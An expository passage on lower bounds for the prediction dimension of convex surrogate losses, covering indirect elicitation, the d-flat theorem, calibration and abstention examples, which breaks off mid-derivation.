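# Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner's lower bounds on the prediction dimension of convex surrogate losses

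## Surrogate losses and why a consistent one must indirectly elicit its target

In supervised machine learning, a loss function scores a model's predictions against what actually happened. The loss one cares about is often too hard to minimise directly, so practitioners train the model on a surrogate loss and translate its output into an answer to the original task. In *Unifying lower bounds on prediction dimension of convex surrogates*, Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) prove a lower bound on how many real numbers the model must output for this to work when the surrogate is convex, which makes training tractable. The argument has two steps. First, if training on the surrogate solves the task in the limit, then every exact minimiser of the surrogate must translate into a correct answer, a condition known as indirect elicitation. Second, a convex surrogate with d outputs can meet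 that condition only if certain sets of probability distributions contain large linear slices, called d-flats.

Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, all at the University of Colorado Boulder, posted a first version in February 2021 as *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* and presented the work at NeurIPS that December. Finocchiaro then reworked it as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Designing Consistent and Convex Surrogates for General Prediction Tasks* (2022).

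### Why a surrogate, and why a small convex one

In a spam filter, the outcome y is +1 for spam and −1 for anything else, the model outputs a score u, and the filter's answer is the sign of u. The natural loss is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This loss is a step function of u, so raising a spam email's score from −2 to −1 leaves the loss at 1. The slope therefore doesn't show an optimiser which way to move u, and finding the best classifier is NP-hard in general.

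Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − uy), instead falls as the score u moves towards the correct label y. Suppose 70% of the messages that look a certain way are spam. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is 0.7(1 − u) + 0.3(1 + u) = 1 − 0.4u, which falls to 0.6 at u = 1. Above u = 1, the expected loss rises. The best score is therefore 1, and because it is positive, the filter labels these messages "spam", which also minimises expected 0-1 loss.

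Hinge loss is convex in u, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so an optimiser that stops where the slope is zero has found the lowest value. If the model is linear in its parameters, the average loss over the training data is convex in those parameters too.

One number is enough for two labels. With n labels, a surrogate for any task with finitely many answers can output n − 1 numbers that estimate the label probabilities, and the answer can be computed from them. With 100,000 labels, that means 99,999 outputs. Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, note that the computation required by several optimisation algorithms grows linearly or even quadratically with the number of outputs. In information retrieval and structured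 prediction, an outcome may be a whole ranking or a whole sentence, and ten items already have 3,628,800 possible orderings. Nueve, Waggoner and colleagues (2024), in *Trading off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for Multiclass Classification*, warn that optimisation may become computationally infeasible in these settings. This is why researchers study how small the prediction dimension d, the number of real coordinates in a surrogate prediction, can be.

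### Properties and elicitation

A target loss ℓ(r, y) scores an answer r to the target task against the outcome y. A surrogate loss L(u, y) scores a prediction u consisting of d real numbers, and a link ψ turns u into an answer ψ(u). In the spam filter, the link is the sign function. The symbol p denotes the distribution of the outcome Y given the features x of a single case. Most of the analysis involves one p at a time and omits x.

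A property γ assigns to each distribution p the set of predictions that are correct for it. The mean and the most likely label are both properties. If two labels tie for most likely, the set contains both. The level set γ_r is the set of distributions for which r is correct. For the spam filter, the level set of "spam" contains every distribution that gives spam a probability of at least 1/2.

A loss elicits a property if, under each distribution, the property's values are exactly the minimisers of the expected loss. Squared loss elicits the mean, by a one-line calculation:

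$$\mathbb{E}_p (u-Y)^2 = u^2 - 2u\,\mathbb{E}_p[Y] + \mathbb{E}_p[Y^2], \qquad \frac{d}{du} = 2u - 2\,\mathbb{E}_p[Y] = 0 \iff u = \mathbb{E}_p[Y].$$

Any loss whose expected value attains a minimum under every distribution p elicits a property, which maps each p to the set of predictions that minimise the expected loss. But some properties have no loss that elicits them. If a prediction minimises the expected loss under both p and q, it also does so under every mixture of the two, because the expected loss under a mixture is the mixture of the expected losses. The level sets of an elicitable property are therefore convex. An outcome that is certainly 0 and one that is certainly 1 both have variance 0, but a fair coin toss between them has variance 1/4, so the variance has a level set that is not convex and no loss elicits it.

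That matters for the scope of the theory, because people still want to estimate the variance. Finocchiaro and colleagues sort prediction problems into four types, by whether the task comes with a target loss or only a target statistic, and by whether the set of possible predictions is finite or continuous.

| | Target loss | Target statistic only |
|---|---|---|
| Finite predictions | Classification under 0-1 loss | Cautious weather advice |
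| Continuous predictions | Least-squares regression | Estimating the variance |

In the weather example, a forecaster should say "sunny" only if the chance of sun is at least 3/4, and otherwise name whichever of rain and snow is more likely. No target loss produces this rule. If one did, "sunny" and "rainy" would have equal expected losses on part of the line where the chance of sun is 3/4, and "sunny" and "snowy" would have equal expected losses on the rest of it. Expected losses are linear in the distribution p, so both ties would extend along the whole line, and "rainy" and "snowy" would tie there as well. But those two must also tie wherever rain and snow are equally likely, which is a different line crossing the first. A linear function that vanishes on two crossing lines in the triangle of distributions vanishes everywhere, so "rainy" and "snowy" would always tie, which contradicts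 the rule.

### Three conditions on a surrogate

Consistency is what one actually wants from a surrogate: driving its expected loss to the minimum should drive the linked predictions to correct ones. When there is a target loss, the definition is direct. Let D be a joint distribution of features X and outcomes Y, and let f be a hypothesis, a function from features to surrogate predictions. Write R_L(f) for its expected surrogate loss under D, R_ℓ(ψ∘f) for the expected target loss of its linked answers, and a star for the lowest value that each can approach as f varies. The pair (L, ψ) is consistent if, for every sequence of hypotheses f₁, f₂, …,

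$$R_L(f_m) \to R_L^* \;\Longrightarrow\; R_\ell(\psi\circ f_m) \to R_\ell^*.$$

When the target is only a statistic γ, the right-hand side has no ℓ. Finocchiaro and colleagues instead use a measure of error μ(r, p) ≥ 0, which can be any function that equals zero exactly when r is correct for p. Consistency for a property then requires that the average of μ(ψ(f_m(X)), D_X) over X go to zero, where D_X is the distribution of Y given X.

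The definition for a target loss is a special case of the definition for properties. Given a target loss ℓ, let γ be the property it elicits and let μ be the regret, which is the expected target loss of r under p minus the smallest achievable expected loss. Regret is zero exactly when r is correct, so it is a valid choice of μ. Its average over X is the total excess target loss, so the two definitions impose the same requirement. The definition for properties is strictly broader because it also covers the variance and the weather rule, which have no target loss. A theorem proved for properties therefore covers all four types.

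Checking consistency directly is awkward, because it involves whole sequences of functions on the feature space. For finite tasks with a target loss the literature mostly checks calibration instead, which concerns one distribution at a time. For every p, the predictions that link to wrong answers must keep their surrogate loss bounded away from the minimum. With L(u; p) for the expected surrogate loss of u under p, and L*(p) for the lowest value it can approach as u varies, the condition is

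$$\inf\{\,L(u;p) : \psi(u)\notin\gamma(p)\,\} \;>\; L^*(p).$$

For finite tasks with a target loss, calibration and consistency are equivalent. Calibration also has a version for continuous predictions, which requires the target regret of ψ(u) to go to zero whenever the surrogate regret of u does.

Indirect elicitation drops the near-minimisers altogether. Let Γ be the property that L itself elicits, so that Γ_u is the set of distributions under which u is an optimal surrogate prediction. The pair (L, ψ) indirectly elicits γ if

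$$\Gamma_u \subseteq \gamma_{\psi(u)} \quad \text{for every } u.$$

Indirect elicitation requires that whenever u is exactly optimal for the surrogate, its translation is correct for the target. It requires nothing of a u that is only close to optimal.

### Consistency implies indirect elicitation

In their first theorem, Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that if a surrogate and link are consistent for a property, or for a loss that elicits it, then they indirectly elicit that property. To prove this, they suppose that the surrogate and link do not indirectly elicit the property and construct a sequence of hypotheses that violates consistency.

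Suppose (L, ψ) does not indirectly elicit γ. Then there is a distribution p and a prediction u that minimises the expected surrogate loss under p, although ψ(u) is wrong for p. Choose a joint distribution that puts all its weight on a single feature value x, with outcomes there distributed as p, and let every hypothesis in the sequence be the same function, which outputs u at x. Its expected surrogate loss equals the minimum at every step, so it converges to the minimum, but the error μ(ψ(u), p) stays fixed at a positive number. So (L, ψ) is not consistent.

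The argument is short and assumes little about the setting. Textbook definitions require a consistent surrogate to work for all joint distributions of features and outcomes, but here it only has to work for a collection that includes, for each p, one such single-point D. Showing that no surrogate meets this weaker requirement gives a stronger impossibility result. For target losses, the same conclusion also follows because consistency implies calibration, which in turn implies indirect elicitation. An exact minimiser has no gap above the minimum, so under calibration it cannot link to a wrong answer.

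The theorem turns into a statement about dimension once one counts coordinates. The convex consistency dimension of a task, cons_cvx, is the smallest d for which some convex surrogate on d real numbers is consistent for it. The convex elicitation complexity, elic_cvx, is the smallest d for which some convex surrogate indirectly elicits the property. Every surrogate that qualifies for the first count qualifies for the second, so

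$$\mathrm{elic}_{\mathrm{cvx}}(\gamma) \;\le\; \mathrm{cons}_{\mathrm{cvx}}(\gamma) = \mathrm{cons}_{\mathrm{cvx}}(\ell),$$

where the equality applies if there is a loss ℓ that elicits γ. To show that a task needs many outputs, it is enough to show that no convex surrogate with few outputs indirectly elicits it. That is a question about the shapes of level sets, with no sequences or limits in it.

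The one restriction is that the surrogate must be minimizable, meaning that its expected loss attains a minimum under every distribution considered. Otherwise Γ(p) could be empty, and the proof would have no u to start from. Logistic loss, a popular surrogate, fails this condition when a label is certain, because its expected loss keeps decreasing as the score goes to infinity. One can avoid this by considering only distributions that give every label positive probability, or by flattening the loss below some tiny value. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner conjecture that the restriction is unnecessary, at least for finite tasks.

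### How much weaker is indirect elicitation?

If some surrogates indirectly elicit the target without being consistent, elic_cvx may be smaller than the true prediction dimension. The lower bounds are still valid, but they may be too low. Finocchiaro lists the size of this gap as an open question because the bounds from indirect elicitation, the weaker condition, are as tight as the older ones from calibration.

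A surrogate can indirectly elicit its target and still fail to be calibrated just because its link is bad, as a hinge-loss example from Khurana and colleagues shows. Suppose the spam filter answers "spam" only when u ≥ 1. Every exactly optimal score still links to a correct answer. But with 70% spam, a score of 0.999 has expected loss 0.6004, against a minimum of 0.6, and it links to "not spam". Moving the threshold back to 0 fixes this. It is harder to determine whether a surrogate can indirectly elicit a target and yet have no calibrated link at all.

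For polyhedral surrogates, which are convex and piecewise linear like hinge loss, indirect elicitation is enough for consistency. Finocchiaro proves that if a minimizable polyhedral surrogate indirectly elicits a finite property, then for any target loss that elicits the property there is a link that makes the surrogate calibrated, and hence consistent. The proof relies on two features of piecewise-linear functions. First, as a prediction u moves away from Γ(p), the set of minimizers of the expected loss under p, that loss rises at least in proportion to the distance. Second, across all distributions p there are only finitely many different sets Γ(p). One can therefore thicken all of them by some small ε without creating any new overlaps, and choose a link that sends everything within ε of Γ(p) to a correct answer for p. A prediction that links to a wrong answer is then at least ε away from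 Γ(p), so its expected loss exceeds the minimum by at least a fixed amount.

Outside that class the equivalence can fail, and the failure does not take an exotic loss. Khurana and colleagues give what they describe as the first known example. The task has two labels, −1 and +1, plus an option to abstain at a cost of 1/4, so abstaining is right whenever neither label has probability above 3/4. The surrogate takes one real number:

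$$L(u,y) = (1-uy)^2 + |u|.$$

The |u| term puts a kink at zero that is just sharp enough to make u = 0 optimal exactly when abstaining is right, so 0 must link to "abstain". Every small positive u, however, is the unique optimum for some distribution slightly beyond the threshold, so it must link to +1. For instance, 0.01 is optimal when +1 has probability 0.755. At even odds, the right answer is to abstain, but 0.01 has expected loss 1.0101 against a minimum of 1, and smaller positive values of u, which also link to +1, come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Indirect elicitation fully determines the link here, so no other link would do better. Unlike in the polyhedral case, there are infinitely many minimisers arbitrarily close to zero, so no thickening can separate them from it.

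Smoothing out the kink restores calibration, which suggests that differentiability might be the missing condition. Khurana and colleagues prove that it is in one dimension. A convex, differentiable surrogate on a single real number that indirectly elicits a finite target is calibrated for it with a suitable link, provided that for each outcome y the set of minimisers of L(·, y) is non-empty and compact. Roughly, this is because a differentiable loss has one slope per outcome at each u, so Γ_u is the set of distributions under which the average slope is zero. This set is a thin slice of the simplex, whereas the kink produced a fat region. The boundary between two neighbouring answers then coincides with one such slice, and the surrogate predictions on either side of it are in the same order as the answers.

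The equivalence fails again with two real outputs, even when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic). The counterexample has three outcomes and two possible answers. Answer 1 always has a loss of 1, while answer 2 has a loss of 2, 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, so answer 2 is correct when the first outcome is no likelier than the third. The surrogate is quadratic for each outcome, with coefficients chosen so that u = (0, 0) is optimal for every distribution on the line segment where the third outcome has probability exactly 1/2. Indirect elicitation holds, with answer 2 correct along the whole segment, but the two answers tie at one end, (1/2, 0, 1/2).

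Calibration fails because of distributions just beyond that end of the segment. If the first outcome is slightly more likely than the third, only answer 1 is correct, so the surrogate's minimiser must link to 1. These minimisers converge to (0, 0) as the distribution approaches the tie. They are therefore nearly optimal at the other end of the segment, (0, 1/2, 1/2), where only answer 2 is correct, but they still link to 1. The same surrogate is calibrated if the costs change slightly so that the segment lies strictly inside the region for answer 2.

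This led Khurana and colleagues to a stricter condition, strong indirect elicitation, which requires that for every u, all distributions in Γ_u have the same set of correct answers. Ordinary indirect elicitation requires only that they have one correct answer in common. In the counterexample, the tied end of the segment has correct answers {1, 2} and the rest of it has {2}, so the strong condition fails. Like the ordinary condition, the strong one involves only exact minimisers.

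Under the same compactness assumption, strong indirect elicitation implies calibration for convex, differentiable surrogates in any dimension. If the surrogate is also strongly convex for each outcome, the two conditions are equivalent. The proof of necessity generalises the counterexample. Strong convexity makes the minimiser unique and continuous in p, so if two distributions share a minimiser but r is a correct answer for only one of them, predictions that must link to r can come arbitrarily close to that minimiser. The result also applies to the (n − 1)-output fallback for n labels. Squared error on the label probabilities has the probabilities themselves as its unique minimiser, so each Γ_u contains at most one distribution and the strong condition holds trivially. Calibration for every finite target then follows in a few lines, where the original proof took a page.

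The strong condition is not necessary for convex surrogates in general. No polyhedral surrogate satisfies it. Hinge loss, for example, fails because u = 1 is optimal both when the probability of spam is 70%, where only "spam" is correct, and when it is 50%, where either answer is correct. The compactness assumption also excludes some common differentiable losses, such as squared hinge loss, whose minimisers for a given label form an unbounded set. Khurana and colleagues suspect that the result holds without this assumption, although their proof uses it.

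## The d-flat theorem and the test it gives

A surrogate indirectly elicits a target only if each of the surrogate's level sets lies inside one of the target's. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that when a convex surrogate has few outputs, its level sets contain large linear slices of the space of distributions. If the target's level sets contain no such slices, the surrogate therefore needs more outputs.

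### What a d-flat is

Let P be the set of distributions under consideration, and let W be a function that assigns d real numbers to each outcome. If at least one distribution in P makes all d numbers average to zero, then the set of all such distributions is a d-flat:

$$F = \{\,q \in P : \mathbb{E}_q W = 0\,\}.$$

With three outcomes, each distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. A 1-flat is the set of points in the triangle that satisfy a single equation, w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ = 0, with one number wᵢ for each outcome. If a 1-flat contains an interior point, it is a straight line all the way across the triangle, or the whole triangle if the three numbers are all zero. The line can't stop partway, because the equation holds along all of it. A 1-flat through a corner can consist of that corner alone. For example, the numbers 0, 1 and 1 give only the first corner.

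With n outcomes, the distributions form a space of n − 1 dimensions, and each equation removes at most one of them. A d-flat through an interior point therefore has at least n − 1 − d dimensions, which is 99,989 for 100,000 labels and ten outputs. When d reaches n − 1, a flat can be a single point, which fits inside any level set that contains it. So d-flats cannot be used to prove that a task needs more than n − 1 outputs, and no task does, because n − 1 outputs are enough to estimate every probability.

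### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that L is a convex surrogate with d outputs and that u minimises its expected loss under p. The theorem states that some d-flat F contains p and lies entirely within the level set of u:

$$p \in F \subseteq \Gamma_u.$$

The proof uses subgradients, which extend the idea of a slope to functions with kinks. A vector x is a subgradient of a convex function f at u if f(v) ≥ f(u) + x·(v − u) for every v. Where f is smooth, its gradient is the only subgradient, but at a kink there are many. For example, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |u| at zero. The set of all subgradients at a point is the subdifferential, and u minimises f exactly when this set contains zero.

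Take finitely many outcomes first. Since u is optimal for p, zero lies in the subdifferential of the expected loss at u. The expected loss is a weighted sum of convex functions, one per outcome, and every subgradient of such a sum is the same weighted sum of subgradients of its parts. So there are vectors x_y, each a subgradient of L(·, y) at u, for which

$$\sum_y p_y\, x_y = 0.$$

Now set W(y) = x_y. The equation above says that E_p W = 0, so p belongs to the d-flat F that W defines. It remains to show that u is optimal for every other distribution q in F. Averaging the subgradient inequalities with the weights q_y gives, for any alternative prediction v,

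$$\sum_y q_y L(v,y) \;\ge\; \sum_y q_y L(u,y) + \Big(\sum_y q_y x_y\Big)\cdot (v-u) \;=\; \sum_y q_y L(u,y).$$

The middle term vanishes because E_q W = 0. No v does better than u under q, so q is in Γ_u.

With hinge loss, the flat depends on p. In the spam filter, the score u = 1 is optimal when 70% of messages are spam. The loss on a non-spam message has slope 1 there, while the loss on a spam message has a kink, with subgradients from −1 to 0. Choosing −3/7 makes the weighted average zero, since 0.7 × (−3/7) + 0.3 × 1 = 0. With only two outcomes, the resulting 1-flat is a single point, the distribution with 70% spam. Other choices between −1 and 0 give every spam probability from 1/2 to 1, and these points make up the level set of u = 1. The level sets of a convex surrogate are always unions of d-flats. If the surrogate is differentiable, each outcome has only one subgradient at a given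 u, so each non-empty level set is a single d-flat.

The theorem would fail without convexity. One could number the answers to any finite task from 1 to k and define the surrogate loss at a real number u as the target loss of the answer whose number is nearest to u. This surrogate has one output and is consistent, with rounding as the link. But it is a step function, so it is as hard to optimise as the target loss.

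When outcomes are real numbers, the expected loss is an integral, and the rule for subgradients of a finite sum no longer applies. Finocchiaro and colleagues instead use a 1969 theorem of Ioffe and Tikhomirov to exchange the subdifferential and the expectation. This still produces a function W with E_p W = 0, but W(y) is guaranteed to be a subgradient only for outcomes in a set that has probability one under p. Another distribution q might put weight on outcomes outside that set, where W(y) might not be a subgradient. To rule this out, Finocchiaro and colleagues assume that all the distributions have densities with the same support, meaning that they spread their probability over the same set of outcomes. They describe the assumption as mostly a technical convenience and suspect that it can be relaxed.

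### From the theorem to a test

Suppose a convex surrogate with d outputs and a link ψ indirectly elicit a property γ. Pick any distribution p, and let u be an optimal surrogate prediction for it. The theorem and the definition of indirect elicitation then combine into

$$p \in F \subseteq \Gamma_u \subseteq \gamma_{\psi(u)}.$$

So a d-flat through p must fit inside one of the target's level sets. If none does, the task needs at least d + 1 outputs. Because consistency implies indirect elicitation, this bound applies to every minimizable convex surrogate consistent for the task.

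To use the test, one has to know which level set to check, but if p has several correct answers, the link could return any of them. Finocchiaro and colleagues give two versions of the test that handle this ambiguity differently.

| Condition on the target | Condition on p | Outcomes | Level set to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any property | Exactly one correct answer | Finite, or real-valued with common support | That of the one correct answer |
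| Some loss elicits it | In the interior of P | Finite | That of any correct answer |

The version for elicitable properties works because, at an interior p, either every correct answer passes or none does. Suppose r and r′ are both correct for p, and a flat F through p lies inside the level set of r. Let D(q) be the expected target loss of r under q minus that of r′. D is linear in q, is zero at p, and is never positive on F, because r is optimal there. If D were negative at some q in F, it would be positive at points on the other side of p from q. Some of those points are distributions in F because p is interior, which contradicts D never being positive on F. D is therefore zero on all of F, so r′ is optimal there too.

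This argument fails for a target that no loss elicits, such as the rule for cautious weather advice. When the chance of sun is 3/4 and rain and snow each have a chance of 1/8, all three forecasts are correct. The line on which the chance of sun stays at 3/4 lies inside the level set of "sunny", but half of it lies outside the level set of "rainy", because snow is more likely there. The result would depend on which forecast one checked. Finocchiaro and colleagues avoid this by moving a small amount of probability from sun to snow, which makes "snowy" the only correct forecast. No line through the new point stays within the level set of "snowy", so the rule needs at least two outputs.

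### Two tasks at the same distribution

Finocchiaro illustrates the test with several tasks on three outcomes, all at a distribution with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. One task is to estimate the mean when the outcomes are −1, 0 and 1, in that order. The mean is −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1. Squared loss has slope 2(u − y), so at u = 0.1 the theorem's construction gives W the values 2.2, 0.2 and −1.8. These average to zero exactly when the mean is 0.1. The level set is therefore a 1-flat, a line across the triangle from (0, 0.9, 0.1) to (0.45, 0, 0.55). The mean passes the test with d = 1, as it must, because squared loss is a convex surrogate with one output that elicits the mean.

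The other task is to classify the tone of a speech. The labels form a tree, in which speech is either active or non-active, and non-active speech is either median or passive. The answer must be one of the three leaves. It is "active" if that label has probability at least 1/2, and otherwise the more likely of "median" and "passive". As in the weather example, the boundaries between the answers meet in a T shape, so no target loss produces this rule.

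At the chosen distribution, active and passive each have probability 0.3 and median has 0.4, so "median" is the only correct answer. Its level set contains the distributions where active has probability at most 1/2 and median is at least as likely as passive. Suppose a line across the triangle stays inside this set. Both its ends lie on edges of the triangle, where at least one label has probability zero. That label can't be median, because passive would then also need probability zero and active would be certain. Since the line passes through the interior, it can't run along an edge, so one end must have no active speech and the other no passive speech. Call the probability of passive at the first end s and the probability of active at the second end a. Both are at most 1/2. At a fraction t of the way from the first end to the second,

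$$\Pr[\text{active}] + \Pr[\text{passive}] = ta + (1-t)s \le \tfrac12.$$

Median therefore has probability at least 1/2 everywhere on the line. At the chosen distribution its probability is only 0.4, so no such line passes through that distribution, and one output is not enough. Two outputs are enough, because they can estimate the probabilities of two labels, which determine the third. Finocchiaro cites the version of the test for elicitable properties here, but this rule is not elicitable. The version for a single correct answer applies instead.

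A single distribution with no suitable flat is enough to prove the bound, but not every distribution works. When median has probability 0.6 and the other two labels have 0.2 each, the line on which median's probability stays at 0.6 lies inside the level set, so the test proves nothing there.

Passing the test everywhere doesn't prove that d outputs are enough. Suppose a classifier has three labels, A, B and C, and should name one only if its probability is at least 3/4, and abstain otherwise. Every distribution lies on a line along which the most likely label keeps its probability and the correct answer stays the same, so every distribution passes the test with d = 1. But no convex surrogate with one output can work if it attains its minimum under every distribution. Such a surrogate would have an optimal score for each label when that label is certain. Suppose the score for B lies between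 the other two. At that score, the loss for A has a subgradient that is zero or positive, and the loss for C has one that is zero or negative. Under some mixture of A and C, these subgradients average to zero, so the score is also optimal for a distribution in which B is impossible. The score would then have to be linked to B for one distribution and to a different answer for the other. The test misses this because it checks whether a flat fits at each distribution separately, not whether all the flats can come from the same surrogate.

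### The earlier bound on dimension

The construction of a flat from subgradients predates the test. In *On Consistent Surrogate Risk Minimization and Property Elicitation*, Agarwal and Agarwal (2015) considered convex losses with d outputs that elicit a property with a single value for each distribution over n outcomes. They proved that the level set of every value taken at an interior distribution has at least n − d − 1 dimensions. Their proof builds the same set F inside the level set, but their theorem only bounds the level set's dimension. Finocchiaro and colleagues credit this proof and a similar one by Ramaswamy and Agarwal about feasible directions as the source of their key idea.

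In the speech task, a surrogate with one output must have level sets of at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 dimension, and these must fit inside the target's level sets. The level set of "median" has two dimensions, which is enough, but its shape rules out a single output because it contains no straight line through the chosen distribution that reaches the triangle's boundary at both ends. Unlike the 2015 result, the d-flat theorem covers surrogates with several optimal predictions for the same distribution, such as hinge loss.

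### Surrogates that never reach their minimum

The proof takes subgradients at an optimal prediction, so the test also covers only minimizable surrogates. Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−uy)), and exponential loss, e^(−uy), are not minimizable, because neither has a minimiser when the label is certain. If the label +1 has probability p, expected logistic loss is lowest at u = log(p/(1 − p)) and expected exponential loss is lowest at half that value. Both scores grow without limit as p approaches 1.

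Leaving out the distributions that give some label zero probability restores a minimiser for both losses. The argument for the speech task still holds, because the chosen distribution is an interior point and the same calculation rules out a line even if one ignores its endpoints. But this doesn't work for every convex loss, since some have no minimiser even at interior distributions. A loss of e^(−u) for both labels is a trivial example.

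Flattening the loss L means replacing it with max(L, ε) for a small positive ε, which keeps it convex. With ε = 0.01, logistic loss on a positive label stops falling at a score of about 4.6, which is the optimal score under the original loss when a positive label has probability 99%. The flattened loss therefore can't distinguish 99% from 100%, but this doesn't affect a classifier that uses only the sign of the score. A task whose answer changes at 99.5% would need a smaller ε.

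Neither remedy proves the bound for all convex surrogates, so one without a minimiser could in principle need fewer outputs. Finocchiaro and colleagues conjecture that this doesn't happen. They expect that extending property elicitation to allow "infinite" predictions, such as the limit of a score that grows forever in a fixed direction, could remove the restriction. Later work has kept it. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025), for instance, defines indirect elicitation only for minimizable losses. This doesn't exclude the Lovász hinge, because a convex function made of finitely many linear pieces attains its minimum if it is bounded below.

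## Finite tasks: abstaining, ranking and the convex calibration dimension

For tasks with finitely many outcomes and answers, lower bounds on the prediction dimension predate the d-flat theorem. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, defined the convex calibration dimension of a target loss as the smallest d for which some convex surrogate with d outputs is calibrated for it. Calibration and consistency are equivalent for these tasks, so this dimension nearly equals the convex consistency dimension. The main difference is that Ramaswamy and Agarwal also count surrogates that never reach their minimum, so their lower bounds cover logistic loss without modifying it.

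### Upper bounds from the loss matrix

A finite target loss is a matrix with one row per outcome and one column per answer, so with n outcomes, each column is a point in n-dimensional space. The affine dimension of the matrix is the dimension of the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional analogue that contains every column. Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that the convex calibration dimension is at most n − 1 and at most the affine dimension, which never exceeds the matrix's rank.

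In their surrogate for the affine bound, a prediction is a point in the convex hull of the columns, described by d coordinates. The loss on outcome y is the point's y-th entry. Expected loss is therefore linear in the prediction, so some corner of the hull minimises it, and every corner is the column of one answer. A steep enough penalty for leaving the hull extends the surrogate to all of R^d.

The affine dimension can be much smaller than the general bound. Suppose the task is to predict a string of ten bits and the loss counts the wrong ones. There are 1,024 outcomes, so the general bound gives 1,023 outputs, but the affine dimension is at most 10, so ten are enough. The affine dimension can also be much larger than the number of outputs needed. If the labels are ratings from 1 to n and the loss is the distance between the predicted and true rating, the affine bound gives n − 1, but the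 surrogate |u − y| is calibrated with a single output.

### The feasible-directions bound

The lower bound starts from a distribution p and an answer r that is correct for it. Let S(p) be the subspace of feasible directions, in which one can move a little both ways from p without leaving the level set of r. Let ‖p‖₀ be the number of outcomes to which p gives positive probability. Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that

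$$\text{convex calibration dimension} \;\ge\; \|p\|_0 - \dim S(p) - 1.$$

With three outcomes, a level set is typically a polygon in the triangle of distributions. S(p) has dimension two if p is inside the polygon, one if p is on an edge and zero if p is at a corner. The bound is therefore strongest where many answers tie.

Under 0-1 loss with n labels, all the labels tie at the uniform distribution p. The level set of label 1 contains the distributions q with q₁ ≥ q_y for every other label y. Moving from p in some direction and in its opposite without breaking any of these inequalities requires keeping all the probabilities equal, and only p itself has equal probabilities. So S(p) has dimension zero and the lower bound is n − 1, which matches the upper bound. With 100,000 labels, a convex surrogate that is consistent for every distribution needs 99,999 outputs.

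Finocchiaro and colleagues recover the same bound from the d-flat theorem for minimizable surrogates. Suppose that d outputs are enough and that p gives all n outcomes positive probability. Then some d-flat through p lies inside the level set of r, and by the rank-nullity theorem it has at least n − 1 − d dimensions. Because p is an interior point, one can move both ways in any direction along the flat and stay in it, and so in the level set. Hence

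$$\dim S(p) \ge n-1-d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d \ge n - 1 - \dim S(p).$$

If p gives some outcomes probability zero, one deletes them and repeats the argument with the ‖p‖₀ that remain.

Ramaswamy and Agarwal's own proof works even when no optimal prediction exists, because it uses a sequence of predictions whose expected loss approaches the minimum. Approximate subgradients at each prediction give a linear slice through p, and some of these slices converge to a slice that lies inside a single level set. The theorem states only the dimension of this limiting slice, but the slice is itself a d-flat. For finite tasks with a target loss, the proof therefore appears to justify the d-flat test at interior distributions for every non-negative convex surrogate, even if it never reaches its minimum. Finocchiaro and colleagues leave that as a conjecture.

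### Abstaining with three labels

The d-flat test improves on the older bound when a classifier may abstain. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one and 1/2 for abstaining. Abstaining then minimizes expected loss when no label has probability above 1/2. With three labels, the distributions that meet this condition form a smaller triangle inside the triangle of all distributions, with its corners at the midpoints of the outer triangle's sides.

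The uniform distribution is at the centre. Abstaining stays correct after a small move in any direction, so S(p) has two dimensions and the older bound is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. The distribution (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) is on an edge of the inner triangle. Abstaining stays correct after a small move either way along that edge, but not along any other line, so S(p) has one dimension and the bound is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

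Finocchiaro and colleagues apply the d-flat test at the centre. To stay in the abstaining region, which is the inner triangle, a 1-flat (a line) through the centre would have to meet the outer boundary at two of the midpoints. But a line from a midpoint through the centre ends at the opposite corner, where one label is certain. Every line through the centre therefore leaves the abstaining region, so the task needs at least two outputs. Two are enough, because n − 1 = 2.

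The older bound uses only local information, and near the centre the correct answer never changes, so the bound is trivial there. A flat must extend to the boundary of the space of distributions, so the test based on flats also depends on the shape of the level set far from p.

### Abstaining with many labels

For larger n, Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal designed a convex surrogate with only ⌈log₂ n⌉ outputs, which Finocchiaro also analyses. Each label y gets its own corner b(y) of the cube {−1, 1}^d, and the loss is

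$$L(u,y) = \max\Big(0,\; 1 + \max_j\big(-b_j(y)\,u_j\big)\Big).$$

For outcome y, this loss is 0 at y's corner, 2 at every other label's corner and 1 at the origin. These values are twice the losses for a correct label, a wrong label and abstaining, respectively.

To see why it works, take any two labels. Their corners differ in some coordinate, so their losses at any prediction add up to at least 2. The expected loss is then at least 1 when the two labels are equally likely and no others are possible, and the origin and both corners achieve this minimum. Every distribution in which no label has probability above 1/2 is a mixture of such fifty-fifty distributions, so the origin is optimal for it. If label y has probability at least 1/2, the distribution is a mixture of certainty about y and fifty-fifty distributions that include y, so y's corner is optimal. The expected loss is 1 at the origin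 and 2(1 − p_y) at the corner, so neither is optimal outside its own region. Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that a surrogate is calibrated if the level sets of finitely many predictions together cover all distributions and each lies inside a level set of the target.

With 1,000 labels, this surrogate has ten outputs. The d-flat test can't show that so many are necessary, as the following calculation, which is not taken from these papers, makes clear. Suppose that no label has probability above 1/2 under p. Then no p_y exceeds the sum of the others, so the probabilities can serve as the side lengths of a closed polygon in the plane, possibly a flattened one. Let W(y) be the unit vector along side y. The polygon closes, so Σ p_y W(y) = 0 and W defines a 2-flat through p. For any q in this flat,

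$$q_y = \big|q_y W(y)\big| = \Big|\sum_{z\ne y} q_z W(z)\Big| \le \sum_{z\neq y} q_z = 1 - q_y,$$

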